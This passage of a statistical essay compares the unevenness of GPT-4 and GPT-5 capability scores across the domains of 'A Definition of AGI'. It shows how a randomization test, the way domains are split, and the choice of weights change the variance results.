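A randomization test is better suited to a fixed list of domains. We first subtract each model's average from its ten scores, so that only the unevenness remains. Then, for each domain, we either swap the adjusted GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores or leave them alone. In 53 percent of the 1,024 possible combinations, the two variances differ by at least as much as they do in the real data. The change in spread is therefore unremarkable, even if we care only about these ten domains and don't assume that scores are normally distributed.

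However, no test can correct for an arbitrary list of domains. *A Definition of AGI* divides mathematics into five subjects and long-term memory storage into three kinds of memory, which it then divides into nine abilities. Suppose we count each of these parts as a full domain, scored out of ten.

| List of domains | Number | Slope *b* | Spread, GPT-4 → GPT-5 | Pitman-Morgan *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
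| As published | 10 | −0.29 | 2.69 → 3.13 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics split into five | 14 | −0.54 | 3.24 → 3.28 | 0.05 |
| Memory storage split into three | 12 | −0.09 | 2.65 → 3.56 | 1.29 |
| Memory storage split into nine | 18 | +0.14 | 2.41 → 3.67 | 2.62 |

In the last row, the catch-up disappears and the widening becomes statistically significant, although the models are the same. Both models scored zero for memory storage, so splitting it into nine kinds adds eight more zeros at each date and no new information. The test treats these zeros as independent evidence, even though a model lacks all nine kinds of memory for the same reason. Medical researchers avoid a similar mistake when they study families. *Evidence of batch effects masking treatment effect in GAW20 methylation data* selected one person at random from each of 140 families before applying the Pitman-Morgan test to DNA measurements,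 because relatives resemble one another.

Splitting a domain into parts gives it more weight, so the number of parts should reflect a deliberate decision about the domain's importance. *A Definition of AGI* gives each broad domain a 10 percent weight "to prioritize breadth", which is a clear reason but not the only defensible one. Economists make a similar choice when they weight countries by population, as Barro did. Population weights suit studies of differences between people's average national incomes, while equal weights suit studies of differences between countries.

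Domains could be weighted by usage, much as economies can be weighted by population. Equal weights would measure evenness across kinds of ability, while usage weights would measure evenness across the work people bring to the system. But people may stop using a system for tasks it does badly, which would make its profile look more even. If a system scores 40 in one domain and 80 in another, its spread is 20 with equal weights. If use of the weaker domain then drops to 10 percent of the total, the weighted spread falls to 12 without any change in the scores. Usage weights should therefore stay fixed at their values on a single date.
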